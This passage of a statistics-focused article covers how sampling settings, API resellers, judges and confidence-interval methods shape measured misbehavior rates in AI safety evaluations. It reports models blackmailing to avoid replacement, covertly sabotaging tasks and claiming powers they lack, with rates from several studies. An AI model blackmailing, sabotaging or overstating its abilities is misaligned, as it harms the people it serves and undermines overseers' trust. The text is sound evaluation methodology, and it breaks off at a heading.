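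| xAI (2025) | 1.0 | 0 to 2 | Repetition penalties and stop sequences on reasoning models |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 1.0, which the company converted to 0.3 for V3 | 0 to 2 | Temperature and top-p on its reasoning model |
| Qwen (2025) | Varies by model | 0 to just under 2 | No general restriction on temperature |
| Moonshot (2025) | 0.6 for Kimi K2, 1.0 for Kimi K2 Thinking | 0 to 1 | No general restriction on temperature |

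Vellum, which makes tools for building with language models, lists the same default temperature of 1.0 and the same ranges for the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google APIs. A default of 1.0 is common, but Cohere, another model developer, uses 0.3.

**Models that reject or ignore temperature.** OpenAI fixed temperature at 1 on its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and most of its later reasoning models have had the same restriction. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic told developers to set temperature or top-p but not both. It then removed temperature, top-p and top-k from Claude Opus 4.7, which AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* dates to April 16, 2026. Fable 5.2 returns an error for some values of these settings, and for attempts to switch off reasoning or force the model to use a particular tool. Older scenarios that relied on any of these can't run unchanged on Fable 5.2.

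In late 2025, Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended leaving temperature at 1.0. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* explained that lower values could cause looping or worse performance. An evaluator who set Gemini 3's temperature to 0 for consistency might therefore have measured problems caused by that setting.

Google deprecated the three sampling settings on July 21, 2026. Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore any values a researcher sets for them, and Google said that later generations would return an error. Google Cloud now tells developers to remove the settings when they move to Gemini 4, and says that Gemini 3 models manage their own sampling. Outsiders therefore don't know what temperature these models use, or whether it stays the same from one request to the next.

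Google suggests that developers who want more predictable output write explicit rules into the model's instructions. This may help product developers, but evaluators can't use it because new instructions change the scenario being tested.

In March 2025 DeepSeek announced that its API would convert the temperatures users requested for its V3 model, multiplying those between 0 and 1 by 0.3 and subtracting 0.7 from those above 1. A researcher who requested 1.0 got 0.3, and had to request 1.7 to get 1.0. In the one-decision example, the misbehavior rate would be 0.07% with a request of 1.0 and 10% with a request of 1.7.

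DeepSeek's API made the conversion. The model's weights are public, so another company hosting them could apply the requested 1.0 directly. Two teams could therefore report testing the same model at the same temperature when one had tested it at 0.3 and the other at 1.0. DeepSeek announced the conversion for V3, and it may or may not apply to later models. In 2025, the API for the company's reasoning model accepted a temperature setting without an error but ignored it.

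### Resellers and other software in between

Many studies that test models from several developers use a reseller such as OpenRouter instead of each developer's own API. The reseller offers models from many companies through a single interface, which saves a lot of work but adds another place where settings can change.

Services differ in how they handle a request that sets a temperature for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenRouter accepts the request but ignores the temperature. A user who sent one through Amazon Bedrock got the error "temperature is deprecated for this model", according to the bug report *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*. The error is more useful to a researcher, because a study using OpenRouter could run Opus 4.7 at "temperature 0", "0.5" and "1", find no difference, and conclude that temperature doesn't affect its misbehavior, when all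 three sets of runs had used the same setting.

OpenRouter also ignored its reasoning-effort setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models until June 22, 2026, although a separate verbosity setting did work. Any study that used the ignored setting before that date to compare low and high effort on these models ran both conditions at the same effort. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* also explains that when a model lacks the requested effort level, the service substitutes the next level the model supports.

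Software on the researcher's own computer can make similar substitutions. According to Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026), Agno's toolkit for building agents used to treat a temperature of 0 as if the user had left it blank. Claude then ran at its default, near 1.0, while the researcher's code and paper would have shown 0. Hosting companies can also set their own defaults, such as the 0.7 in DigitalOcean's *Temperature*.

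The model that answers a request can also change. Since October 8, 2026, Google has sent requests for the retired Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a team that reruns an old script would get answers from a different model. With open-weight models, a reseller may pass requests to several hosting companies, some of which compress the weights to save money.

The practical remedy is to log each request along with the model version, the company that hosted the model, the number of reasoning tokens and the reason the output stopped, as reported in the response. Before the main study, researchers can also compare 20 replies to an open-ended question at temperature 0 with 20 at temperature 1. If the replies at temperature 0 vary as much as those at temperature 1, the setting is probably not reaching the model.

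### Equal settings or each developer's defaults

A study that compares developers can give every model the same stated settings or leave each at its defaults. Lee used default temperatures, while Ariel and Laban set the temperature to 0.7 for all 18 models.

Using the same settings for every model is a standard experimental control. If one model runs at a temperature of 0.3 and another at 1.0, that difference may explain some of the gap between their misbehavior rates. A temperature of 1 is a natural common setting because it leaves each model's probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.7 lacks this justification because it changes every model's probabilities, some more than others.

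Testing each model at its default settings comes closer to what customers get than using one temperature for every model. Most people never change the temperature, and developers presumably train and test their models with the default in mind. If a model blackmails more often at its default setting, that is a fact about the product that buyers want to know, and a study that corrects for the setting would hide it. But defaults change, and when they differ between models, a reader can't tell whether a gap comes from the models or the settings.

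Using the same temperature for every model was the better choice for research when every API allowed it. The newest Claude and Gemini models don't, so a study that sets the temperature for every model must leave out some of the most widely used ones. The sensible design in late 2026 is to use the default where the developer allows nothing else and 1.0 for the remaining models, after checking that a setting of 1.0 is actually applied as 1.0. For most models, using the default and setting 1.0 give the same temperature.

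Reasoning effort is harder to match across models because it has no natural common setting. Researchers could run each model at its default and highest levels and report both rates. If model A misbehaves more than model B at both levels, the choice of effort probably doesn't explain the gap. If the order reverses, reporting only one rate per model would be misleading. Testing both levels doubles the number of runs, but for most studies it would be a better use of money than doubling the runs at one setting.

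### Why temperature 0 gives neither repeatability nor a rate

Some researchers set the temperature to 0 to remove chance from the results. The sampling formula divides by the temperature, which is impossible at 0, so software instead picks the highest-scoring token every time. In principle, the same input should then always produce the same output.

In practice it often doesn't, because of rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, a format called floating point, and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6.

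A language model adds up billions of such numbers for each token. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change how the chip divides up the sums. Other customers' traffic can therefore alter the last digits of a model's scores. Usually this has no effect, but if two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one scores higher, and the runs then diverge as the two Django runs did.

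In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave small models each prompt five times at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 8B produced five identical replies for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. The models ran on Larsen's own installation, without other customers' traffic. Anthropic warns in its software for developers that results won't be fully deterministic even at temperature 0 (reproduced in RubyDoc.info's *Anthropic::Models::Beta::MessageCreateParams#temperature*).

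Even perfect repeatability wouldn't help to measure a misbehavior rate. Suppose again that a run depends on one choice, and that the model misbehaves in 45% of runs at temperature 1 but never at temperature 0. A study of 100 runs at temperature 0 would report a rate of 0%, with a Wilson interval from 0% to about 4%, even though users at the default setting would see misbehavior in almost half of their runs. If the rate at temperature 1 were 55%, the same study would report 100%. The interval is misleading because it is calculated as if the 100 runs were independent, when they all repeat the same run.

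Temperature 0 is more defensible in a study that runs each of many scenarios once. The result is then the share of scenarios in which the model misbehaves when it always picks the most likely next token. That share is meaningful, but it isn't the rate at which users would see misbehavior at temperature 1.

A fixed random seed causes a similar problem. The seed is a number that determines the computer's "random" choices, and Cohere's documentation shows two requests with the same seed returning the same text. Fixing the seed is useful for finding bugs, but a study of misbehavior needs a different seed for every run.

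### Larsen's test of seeds and temperatures

Larsen's study also gives the most direct evidence on how temperature affects safety decisions. It tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from two standard collections. Each model answered each request 20 times, five at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

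Depending on the model, 18.4% to 27.7% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 replies. The next table shows the number of these label changes, which Larsen calls flips, among the five replies at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 4.9% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 9.9% | 17.6% |
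| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 12.6% | 18.4% |

Flips became more common as the temperature rose, though Qwen 3 8B's flip rate hardly changed above 0.3. The models did not become more harmful overall, and full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that the models may have become less coherent and so less able to help with the request.

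The flip rate also rises with the number of replies sampled per prompt. If a model has a 10% chance of complying with a prompt and a 90% chance of refusing, about 41% of sets of five replies would contain a flip, compared with about 88% of sets of 20. Unlike misbehavior rates, flip rates therefore can't be compared between studies that sampled different numbers of replies.

Larsen recommends one reply per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, and more at higher ones. This advice is for finding the label a model gives most often, which takes far fewer runs than measuring how often it gives the others. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the most common label among five replies 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Some agreement was guaranteed, because the single reply was one of the five. The high figure at temperature 0 shows only that the model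 repeats itself at that setting, not that the label would be right for a user at temperature 1.

The percentages may not apply to other studies. Larsen tested no larger models, which may be steadier. The models wrote single replies of up to 512 tokens with no tools, so the results are weak evidence about agents that act over many steps. The disagreements were also concentrated in unclear cases. Labels were unstable for 89.3% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text, but for none of the 15 about self-harm.

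Some flips came from the labelling. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average flip rate across the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The judge also ran at its default temperature of 1.0 and sometimes gave different labels to identical text. The finding that decisions vary with the seed still holds, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how the study defines a decision.

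### A replication of the blackmail scenario

In 2026 another group repeated Anthropic's blackmail scenario on 22 models from nine developers. They ran each condition 100 times at temperature 1.0 through OpenRouter, and also tested some of the models on espionage and on canceling an emergency alert. The study produced about 7,000 labelled responses for roughly $440, or about six cents each, so cost is not a good reason to stop at 20 runs in text-only scenarios.

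The recent Claude and GPT models in the test misbehaved in 0% or 1% of runs under every condition, while DeepSeek V3.2 blackmailed in 94%. The results for two of the older models can be compared with Anthropic's. Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 99% of runs, close to Anthropic's 96%, and GPT-4.1 did so in 91%, compared with Anthropic's 80%.

The 11-point gap for GPT-4.1 could be due to chance, but a gap at least that large would appear only about 3% of the time if the underlying rate were the same in both studies. Other differences between the studies are therefore worth checking.

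The prompts were similar and may have been identical. The group used a version of Anthropic's published code adapted for Inspect, and its baseline had the same goal conflict and threat of replacement. But a minor difference in the text could easily move the rate by 11 points, since one added sentence can move it by 20 or more. When the group told GPT-4.1 that a compliance team would review its actions, the rate fell from 91% to 71%. An instruction not to jeopardize human safety reduced it to 9%.

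Both studies name the model as GPT-4.1, but the replication doesn't give a dated version. OpenAI could have changed how it serves the model between the two studies, though there is no evidence that it did.

Temperature seems a less likely cause. Anthropic's main post doesn't state the temperature used, so the settings may have differed. But in the one-decision example, a model that misbehaves 91% of the time at temperature 1 would need a temperature of about 1.7 to fall to 80%, and researchers rarely use a value that high. Real runs don't follow that example exactly, so this doesn't rule temperature out.

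The judges certainly differed. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7 with some string matching, and the replication used GPT-4o. The choice of judge can change the measured rate. In Larsen's data, one judge found full compliance in 5.6% of 35,005 replies, and the other found it in 8.3% of the same replies. The blackmail scenario has clearer outcomes than many of Larsen's prompts, but models sometimes hint at a threat without making it, and two judges could classify those emails differently.

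The most plausible explanation for the 11-point gap is a mix of chance, the judge and small differences in the code. Having one judge relabel both sets of transcripts would show how much the labelling contributed, and running the original code on GPT-4.1 again would test the other two. Until someone does this, the gap is a reasonable guide to how far two careful studies of the same model can disagree. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta had the same rate in Anthropic's own runs, so GPT-4.1's 91% in the replication and Grok 3 Beta's 80% in Anthropic's chart don't show that OpenAI's model blackmails more often.

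## Putting an interval around one model's rate

GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 80% of Anthropic's runs and 91% of the replication's. Each figure comes from 100 runs, and a range of underlying rates could easily have produced it. A 95% interval gives that range. The calculation needs only the number of misbehaving runs, k, and the total number of runs, n. Statisticians have several formulas, which disagree most when a model misbehaves rarely or never.

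A formula's *coverage* is the share of repeated studies in which its interval contains the underlying rate. A "95%" formula with a coverage of 63% makes a study's result look much more certain than it is.

### The textbook formula and why it fails at zero

The formula in most introductory textbooks, which statisticians call the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √[p̂(1 − p̂)/n]

Here p̂ is the reported rate, k/n, and the square root is its standard error. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 96 of 100 runs, so the standard error is 0.0196 and the interval is 92.2% to 99.8%.

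The formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. For 1 misbehaving run in 100, it gives an interval from −1% to 3%, although a rate can't be negative. For 0 in 100, the standard error is √(0 × 1/100) = 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as it would for any number of runs without misbehavior. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer, rejects the formula for this reason.

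The textbook interval is calculated by estimating scatter from the reported rate, which is a mistake because scatter depends on the underlying rate. A model with an underlying rate of 2% will still produce 100 clean runs about 13% of the time. At an underlying rate of 1%, 37% of studies with 100 runs would find no misbehavior. Their estimated scatter would be zero, so their intervals would include only 0% and miss the underlying rate. By the binomial formula, the textbook interval would contain the underlying rate in only 63% of all 100-run studies of this model.

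### The Wilson interval

E. B. Wilson published a better method in 1927. It considers every possible underlying rate p and keeps those that fit the data, meaning that the reported rate is within 1.96 standard errors of p. The standard error now comes from p instead of p̂, so it doesn't vanish when every run is clean. With z = 1.96, the condition is

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² × p(1 − p)/n

This is a quadratic in p, and solving it gives the two ends of the interval:

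[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 96 misbehaving runs out of 100, with z² = 3.84, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Add z²/(2n) to the reported rate: 0.96 + 3.84/200 = 0.9792.
2. Work out the square root: √(0.96 × 0.04/100 + 3.84/40,000) = √0.00048 = 0.0219.
3. Multiply it by 1.96 to get the margin: 0.0429.
4. Subtract and add the margin, then divide by 1 + 3.84/100 = 1.0384. The lower end is 0.9363/1.0384 = 90.2%, and the upper end is 1.0221/1.0384 = 98.4%.

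Gemini 3.1 Pro's count of covert sabotage was 11 of 20. The same steps give a first figure of 0.646, a margin of 0.238 and a divisor of 1.192, so the interval is 34.2% to 74.2%. For 1 of 100, the three numbers are 0.0292, 0.0274 and 1.0384, and the interval is 0.2% to 5.4%.

When no run misbehaves, the lower end is zero and the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²). That is 3.84/103.84, or 3.7%, for 0 of 100, and 3.84/23.84, or 16.1%, for 0 of 20. In the Python library SciPy, `binomtest(96, 100).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` calculates the interval for 96 of 100. Without the method setting, SciPy uses the Clopper–Pearson formula.

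A Wilson interval isn't centered on the reported rate. Anglin (2026) explains in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that its midpoint is what the rate would be if the study had about four extra runs, half of them misbehaving. For 96 misbehaving runs out of 100, the midpoint is 94.3%. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) describes this as a bias toward one half in small samples. The bias is useful for an interval because an extreme result from a small sample is usually somewhat more extreme than the underlying rate. The reported rate should stay at 96%.

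The Agresti–Coull interval is a shortcut based on the same idea. The researcher adds two misbehaving and two clean runs to the data and applies the textbook formula. For 0 misbehaving runs in 100, this gives an upper end of 4.6% and a slightly negative lower end, which the researcher sets to zero. Anglin prefers this version because it is simple.

### Clopper–Pearson and Jeffreys

Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method uses the binomial formula directly instead of approximating it with a bell curve. If k of n runs misbehave, the upper end of the interval is the underlying rate at which k or fewer misbehaving runs would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower end is the rate at which k or more would have that chance. For most counts a computer has to find these rates, but when no runs misbehave, the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is 3.6% for 100 runs and 16.8% for 20.

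The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the underlying rate is, provided the runs are independent and share that rate. However, it is often wider than it needs to be.

Nazeri and colleagues point out that the upper end of the interval can also jump as results come in. After 99 clean runs it is 3.7%, and if run 100 misbehaves it rises to 5.4%. A single mistake by the judge could have the same effect.

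The Jeffreys interval comes from Bayesian statistics, which starts with a *prior*, a statement of how plausible each underlying rate is before anyone sees the runs. The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100% than to rates in the middle. Combining it with the data produces a beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown proportion, with parameters k + ½ and n − k + ½. The interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution. By convention, its lower end is set to zero when no run misbehaves.

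A researcher who accepts the prior can say that the underlying rate has a 95% probability of being inside the Jeffreys interval. People often interpret Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals the same way, but neither method justifies that reading. However, the Jeffreys method does not guarantee 95% coverage at every underlying rate.

| Misbehaving runs | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Jeffreys |
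|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 of 100 | 92.2% to 99.8% | 90.2% to 98.4% | 90.1% to 98.9% | 90.8% to 98.6% |
| 11 of 20 | 33% to 77% | 34% to 74% | 32% to 77% | 34% to 75% |
| 1 of 100 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% | 0.1% to 4.6% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% | 0% to 2.5% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% | 0% to 11.7% |

The choice among the last three methods hardly matters for 96 of 100, but for 0 of 20 it moves the upper end of the interval by five percentage points. A developer who chose the method after seeing no misbehavior could therefore make the model look safer without running more tests. Researchers should pick the method before the study starts.

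Wilson and Jeffreys intervals don't always have 95% coverage. With 100 runs, Wilson's coverage falls to 92% at an underlying rate of 1%, and Jeffreys' falls to 92% at 3%. Clopper–Pearson's is at least 98% at both rates. These shortfalls are small compared with the textbook formula's, and Wilson is a sensible default for a chart of misbehavior rates. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses it because many of its rates were close to zero and came from small groups of tasks, as is usual in misbehavior studies. Clopper–Pearson is better when a decision depends on the interval's upper end, such as when a company will release a model only if it misbehaves in fewer than 5% of runs.

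### Clean results and the rule of three

For a model with no recorded misbehavior, a reader can estimate the upper limit without a computer. If the underlying rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. Kaur traces its formal version to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

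After 100 clean runs, the rule puts the underlying rate below 3% with 95% confidence. After 520, the limit is about 0.6%. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, ten models had 20 clean runs each, so the limit for any one model is 15%. For the average rate of the ten, the limit is 3/200, or 1.5%.

To rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, a study needs enough runs without misbehavior to make 0.99^n at most 0.05. Dividing ln 0.05 by ln 0.99 gives 298.07, so the study needs at least 299 runs. If the model misbehaves in one run, the study needs 473 runs in total to support the same claim.

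The rule gives 3% for 100 clean runs, while Clopper–Pearson gives 3.6%, because the rule is one-sided and puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper limit, whereas a two-sided interval allows 2.5% at each end. For the upper end of a two-sided interval to fall below 1%, a study needs 368 clean runs with Clopper–Pearson and 381 with Wilson. One-sided and two-sided limits are both legitimate, but a report should state which it uses.

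Ruling out a rate of 1% doesn't establish that a model's rate is much lower. A model with an underlying rate of 0.5% is only about 4.5 times as likely to produce 299 clean runs as a model at 1%. Kaur calculates that it would take 458 clean runs to change the odds between those two rates by a factor of ten.

### The argument over normal approximations

The textbook formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Miller recommends the formula for language model tests with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many newer tests are too small for the formula, with tens or hundreds of questions instead of thousands. On one test of 20 questions, the formula gave some models intervals of zero width and others intervals that went past 100%.

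Their main evidence is a simulation in which they drew 100 underlying rates at random, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100). They then measured the coverage of each type of interval, meaning how often it contained the underlying rate. Even with 100 results per set, the textbook 95% interval had only 92.5% coverage. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible, came close to their stated coverage at all four sizes.

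For rare misbehavior, the textbook interval's coverage can be far below its 92.5% average. The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and only about a tenth of those are below 5% or above 95%, where the interval does worst. With 100 runs, the interval's coverage, calculated from the binomial formula, is 94% at an underlying rate of 50% and 63% at a rate of 1%.

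Anglin's simulations gave similar results. They included success rates of up to 95%, equivalent to misbehavior rates as low as 5%. At the higher success rates with fewer than 50 observations, the textbook interval's coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or lower.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the formula usually works when its assumptions hold. But they argue that it is hard to tell in advance how large a sample must be, and that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse in large samples. They don't name a cutoff, which seems right because 100 runs are nearly enough when the rate is 50% but far too few when it is 1%.

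The disagreement with Miller is therefore fairly narrow. Miller's advice is fine for a benchmark with 5,000 questions and a middling score, but Bowyer and colleagues are clearly right about a scenario with 20 or 100 runs and a rate near zero.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) is the closest thing to a reply to Bowyer and colleagues, and it mostly agrees with them. After simulations with samples of 15 to 100, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single yes-or-no rate. The two papers differ over comparisons in which two models answer the same questions, where Arawjo found that an older, non-Bayesian method had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian one that Bowyer and colleagues propose.

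Arawjo's software reports no statistics at all for fewer than 15 results. This is a cautious choice rather than a mathematical limit.

### Standard-error bars and the bootstrap

*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* advises readers to roughly double the error bar when a chart shows only one standard error on each side of a rate. This works for a rate like 79%, but not for rare misbehavior. For 1 of 100, the standard-error bar runs from 0% to 2%, and doubling it gives −1% to 3%, while the Wilson interval reaches 5.4%. For 0 of 100, the bar has no length, so doubling it has no effect.

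A checklist for authors in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) allows one-standard-error bars if the paper identifies them as such. It also warns against symmetric bars that include impossible values, such as negative error rates. A Wilson bar avoids this because it can be longer on one side. For 1 of 100, it extends 0.8 points below the reported rate and 4.4 points above, so the plotting software needs a separate length for each side.

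The article on error bars also suggests replacing the bars with a band that is solid across the 95% interval and fades out toward the ends of the 99% and 99.9% intervals. Readers would then be less likely to treat the end of the bar as a hard boundary.

Some studies use the *bootstrap* instead of a formula. A computer draws n runs at random from the study's n runs, putting each one back before the next draw, and calculates the misbehavior rate of the new set. It repeats this thousands of times, and the interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the resulting rates.

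If all 20 runs in a study were clean, every new set also consists of 20 clean runs, so every rate is zero and the interval has zero width, like the textbook one. More repetitions don't help, because the computer can only draw runs that the study already has. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions and still found the coverage too low. For 1 misbehaving run in 100, the bootstrap interval is about 0% to 3%, and its upper end is again much too low.

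Arawjo found bootstrap intervals overconfident in nearly every small-sample test and strongly advises against them below 100 results. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for tests with many questions unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. Lynch and colleagues used it for the labelling experiment. This did little harm to rates such as 50% and 74% from 90 calls, but a model with no wrong labels would have had an error bar of zero length.

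Anglin proposes a fix for resampling, which is to add one misbehaving run and one clean run to the data before drawing from it. For 0 of 20, the interval then runs from 0% to about 14%, between the Jeffreys and Wilson results. The fix is meant for cases where no simple formula exists, such as scores that combine several kinds of error. For an ordinary misbehavior rate, the Wilson formula is easier.

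### What the interval leaves out

All these formulas assume independent runs with one underlying rate. Pooling runs from several scenarios usually breaks that assumption and makes the interval too narrow. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), for instance, intervals that accounted for repeated trials of the same game were typically about four times as wide as Wilson intervals.

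Even a correct interval covers only the scenario tested. Lee cast Claude Sonnet 5 as an assistant at a water park and had an injured visitor ask for help. The model claimed powers it didn't have in 0 of 100 runs when the visitor's story began with unwanted touching by a stranger, and in 57 of 100 when it began with a dispute over a place by the pool. The Wilson interval for the first result has an upper limit of 3.7%, far below the 57% rate for the second story, although the model, its role and the format were the same. Lee warns that each situation had only one fixed wording, so part of any difference may come from the phrasing.

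The interval applies only to the settings and judge that the study used. For GPT-4.1's blackmail rate, the replication's Wilson interval is 84% to 95%, compared with 71% to 87% for Anthropic's runs. Neither interval accounts for the different judges or for a possible difference in temperature.

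## Testing whether two models' rates differ

A direct test of the difference between GPT-4.1's blackmail rates in Anthropic's runs and in the replication gives some evidence, though not strong, that the rates differ. Many readers would conclude that they don't, because the 95% intervals, 71% to 87% for Anthropic's runs and 84% to 95% for the replication, overlap slightly. It is easy to make the same mistake when a chart compares models from competing developers.

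### P-values

In a statistical test, the *p-value* is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the data if both models had the same underlying rate. Researchers call a gap *statistically significant* at the 5% level if p is 0.05 or less.

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the two models' rates are equal, so a p-value of 0.04 does not mean there is a 4% chance that they are. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) put this first in their list of 25 common misreadings in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*.

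They also stress that a p-value depends on every assumption behind it, including independent runs and comparable conditions. In Lynch and colleagues' labelling experiment, a different output limit changed one model's rate by 24 points. A test that treats the calls as independent gives a p-value of about 0.001 for that change. A small p-value is evidence that something differed, but the difference may be in the settings or the judge rather than the models.

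### Fisher's exact test by hand

Fisher's exact test is the standard method for small counts. Suppose model A misbehaves in 5 of 20 runs and model B in none of 20.

| | Misbehaved | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Model B | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 5 | 35 | 40 |

If the models have the same underlying rate, the five misbehaving runs are equally likely to be any five of the 40. The chance that all five belong to model A is like the chance of dealing five A cards in a row from a pack of 20 A cards and 20 B cards:

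20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38 × 17/37 × 16/36 = 0.0236

Five misbehaving runs for B and none for A would have been just as extreme, so the two-sided test doubles the probability to p = 0.047. A two-sided test is right when either model could have turned out worse.

If both models misbehave, the calculation has to include several possible splits. The chance that a of the misbehaving runs come from model A and b from model B is

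C(n_A, a) × C(n_B, b) / C(n_A + n_B, a + b)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For a split of 4 to 1, the formula gives 14.7%. A split of 5 to 0 is more extreme and adds 2.4%. Doubling the total of 17.1% gives p = 0.34. In Python, `scipy.stats.fisher_exact([[5, 15], [0, 20]])` does the first example.

If one model misbehaves in 0 of 20 runs, another must misbehave in at least 5 of 20 for their rates to differ significantly at the 5% level, since 4 against 0 gives p = 0.11. With 100 runs per model, the minimum is 6, since 5 against 0 gives p = 0.059 and 6 against 0 gives p = 0.029.

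More runs don't raise the requirement above six misbehaving runs against zero. With many runs, if both models have the same underlying rate, each misbehaving run is about equally likely to come from either one, like a coin toss. Six tosses all land the same way about 3% of the time, and five about 6% of the time. A study with 10,000 runs per model would still need six against zero, but it could observe six at a much lower underlying rate.

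Fisher's test is conservative, meaning that its real false alarm rate is usually below 5%. This is because the test treats the total number of misbehaving runs as fixed in advance, though no misbehavior study fixes it, and because small counts allow only a few possible p-values.

*Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2011) uses the example of a trial of two doses of epinephrine for children in cardiac arrest. Of the 34 children on each dose, 7 survived for 24 hours on the standard dose and 1 on the high dose. Fisher's test gives p = 0.054, while two less conservative tests give 0.028 and 0.030.

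One of those alternatives, the mid-p test, counts half the probability of the observed split. It lowers the p-value for 5 of 100 against 0 of 100 from 0.059 to 0.030. For GPT-4.1's two blackmail rates, Fisher's test gives 0.043 and the mid-p test gives 0.029. Either test is defensible if researchers choose it before they see the counts.

### Intervals for the difference

A p-value doesn't show how large the gap is. Newcombe's method gives an interval for the difference between two rates and needs only the Wilson interval for each model. Let d be the difference between the reported rates p̂_A and p̂_B, and let l and u be the lower and upper ends of each model's Wilson interval. Then

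lower end = d − √[(p̂_A − l_A)² + (u_B − p̂_B)²]

upper end = d + √[(u_A − p̂_A)² + (p̂_B − l_B)²]

Gemini 3.1 Pro committed covert sabotage in 11 of 20 runs, while ten other models committed none. The Wilson intervals are 34.2% to 74.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0% to 16.1% for each of the ten. The difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate and that of any one of the ten is therefore 55 points, with an interval from 55 − √(20.8² + 16.1²) = 29 points to 55 + √(19.2² + 0²) = 74 points.

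| Comparison | Misbehaving runs | Fisher's p | Gap in points | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, blackmail | 96 and 95 of 100 | 1.0 | 1 | −5 to 8 |
| GPT-4.1 in the replication and the original, blackmail | 91 and 80 of 100 | 0.043 | 11 | 1 to 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and any one of the ten models, covert sabotage | 11 and 0 of 20 | 0.00015 | 55 | 29 to 74 |
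| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, any unauthorized intervention | 19 and 13 of 20 | 0.044 | 30 | 5 to 52 |

The data contain no evidence that Claude Opus 4 blackmails more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sabotage result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The last comparison counts open interference as well as covert sabotage. Its 30-point gap is barely statistically significant, and the underlying gap could be as small as 5 points or as large as 52.

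Miller gives a simpler formula for benchmarks with many questions. It divides the difference between the two models' rates by the standard error of that difference, which is the square root of the sum of the models' squared standard errors. For 11 of 20 against 0 of 20, the second model's estimated standard error is zero, so the formula gives a p-value below one in a million, while Fisher's test gives about one in 7,000. Both lead to the same conclusion here, but with a smaller gap the formula's error could change it.

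Fagerland and colleagues found that Newcombe's interval performs acceptably with at least 40 observations per group, even when both rates are close to 0% or 100%. With 20 runs, its endpoints are approximate. For small groups, the researchers rate the Agresti–Min interval, a computer-intensive exact method, as the best.

### Why ratios are unstable

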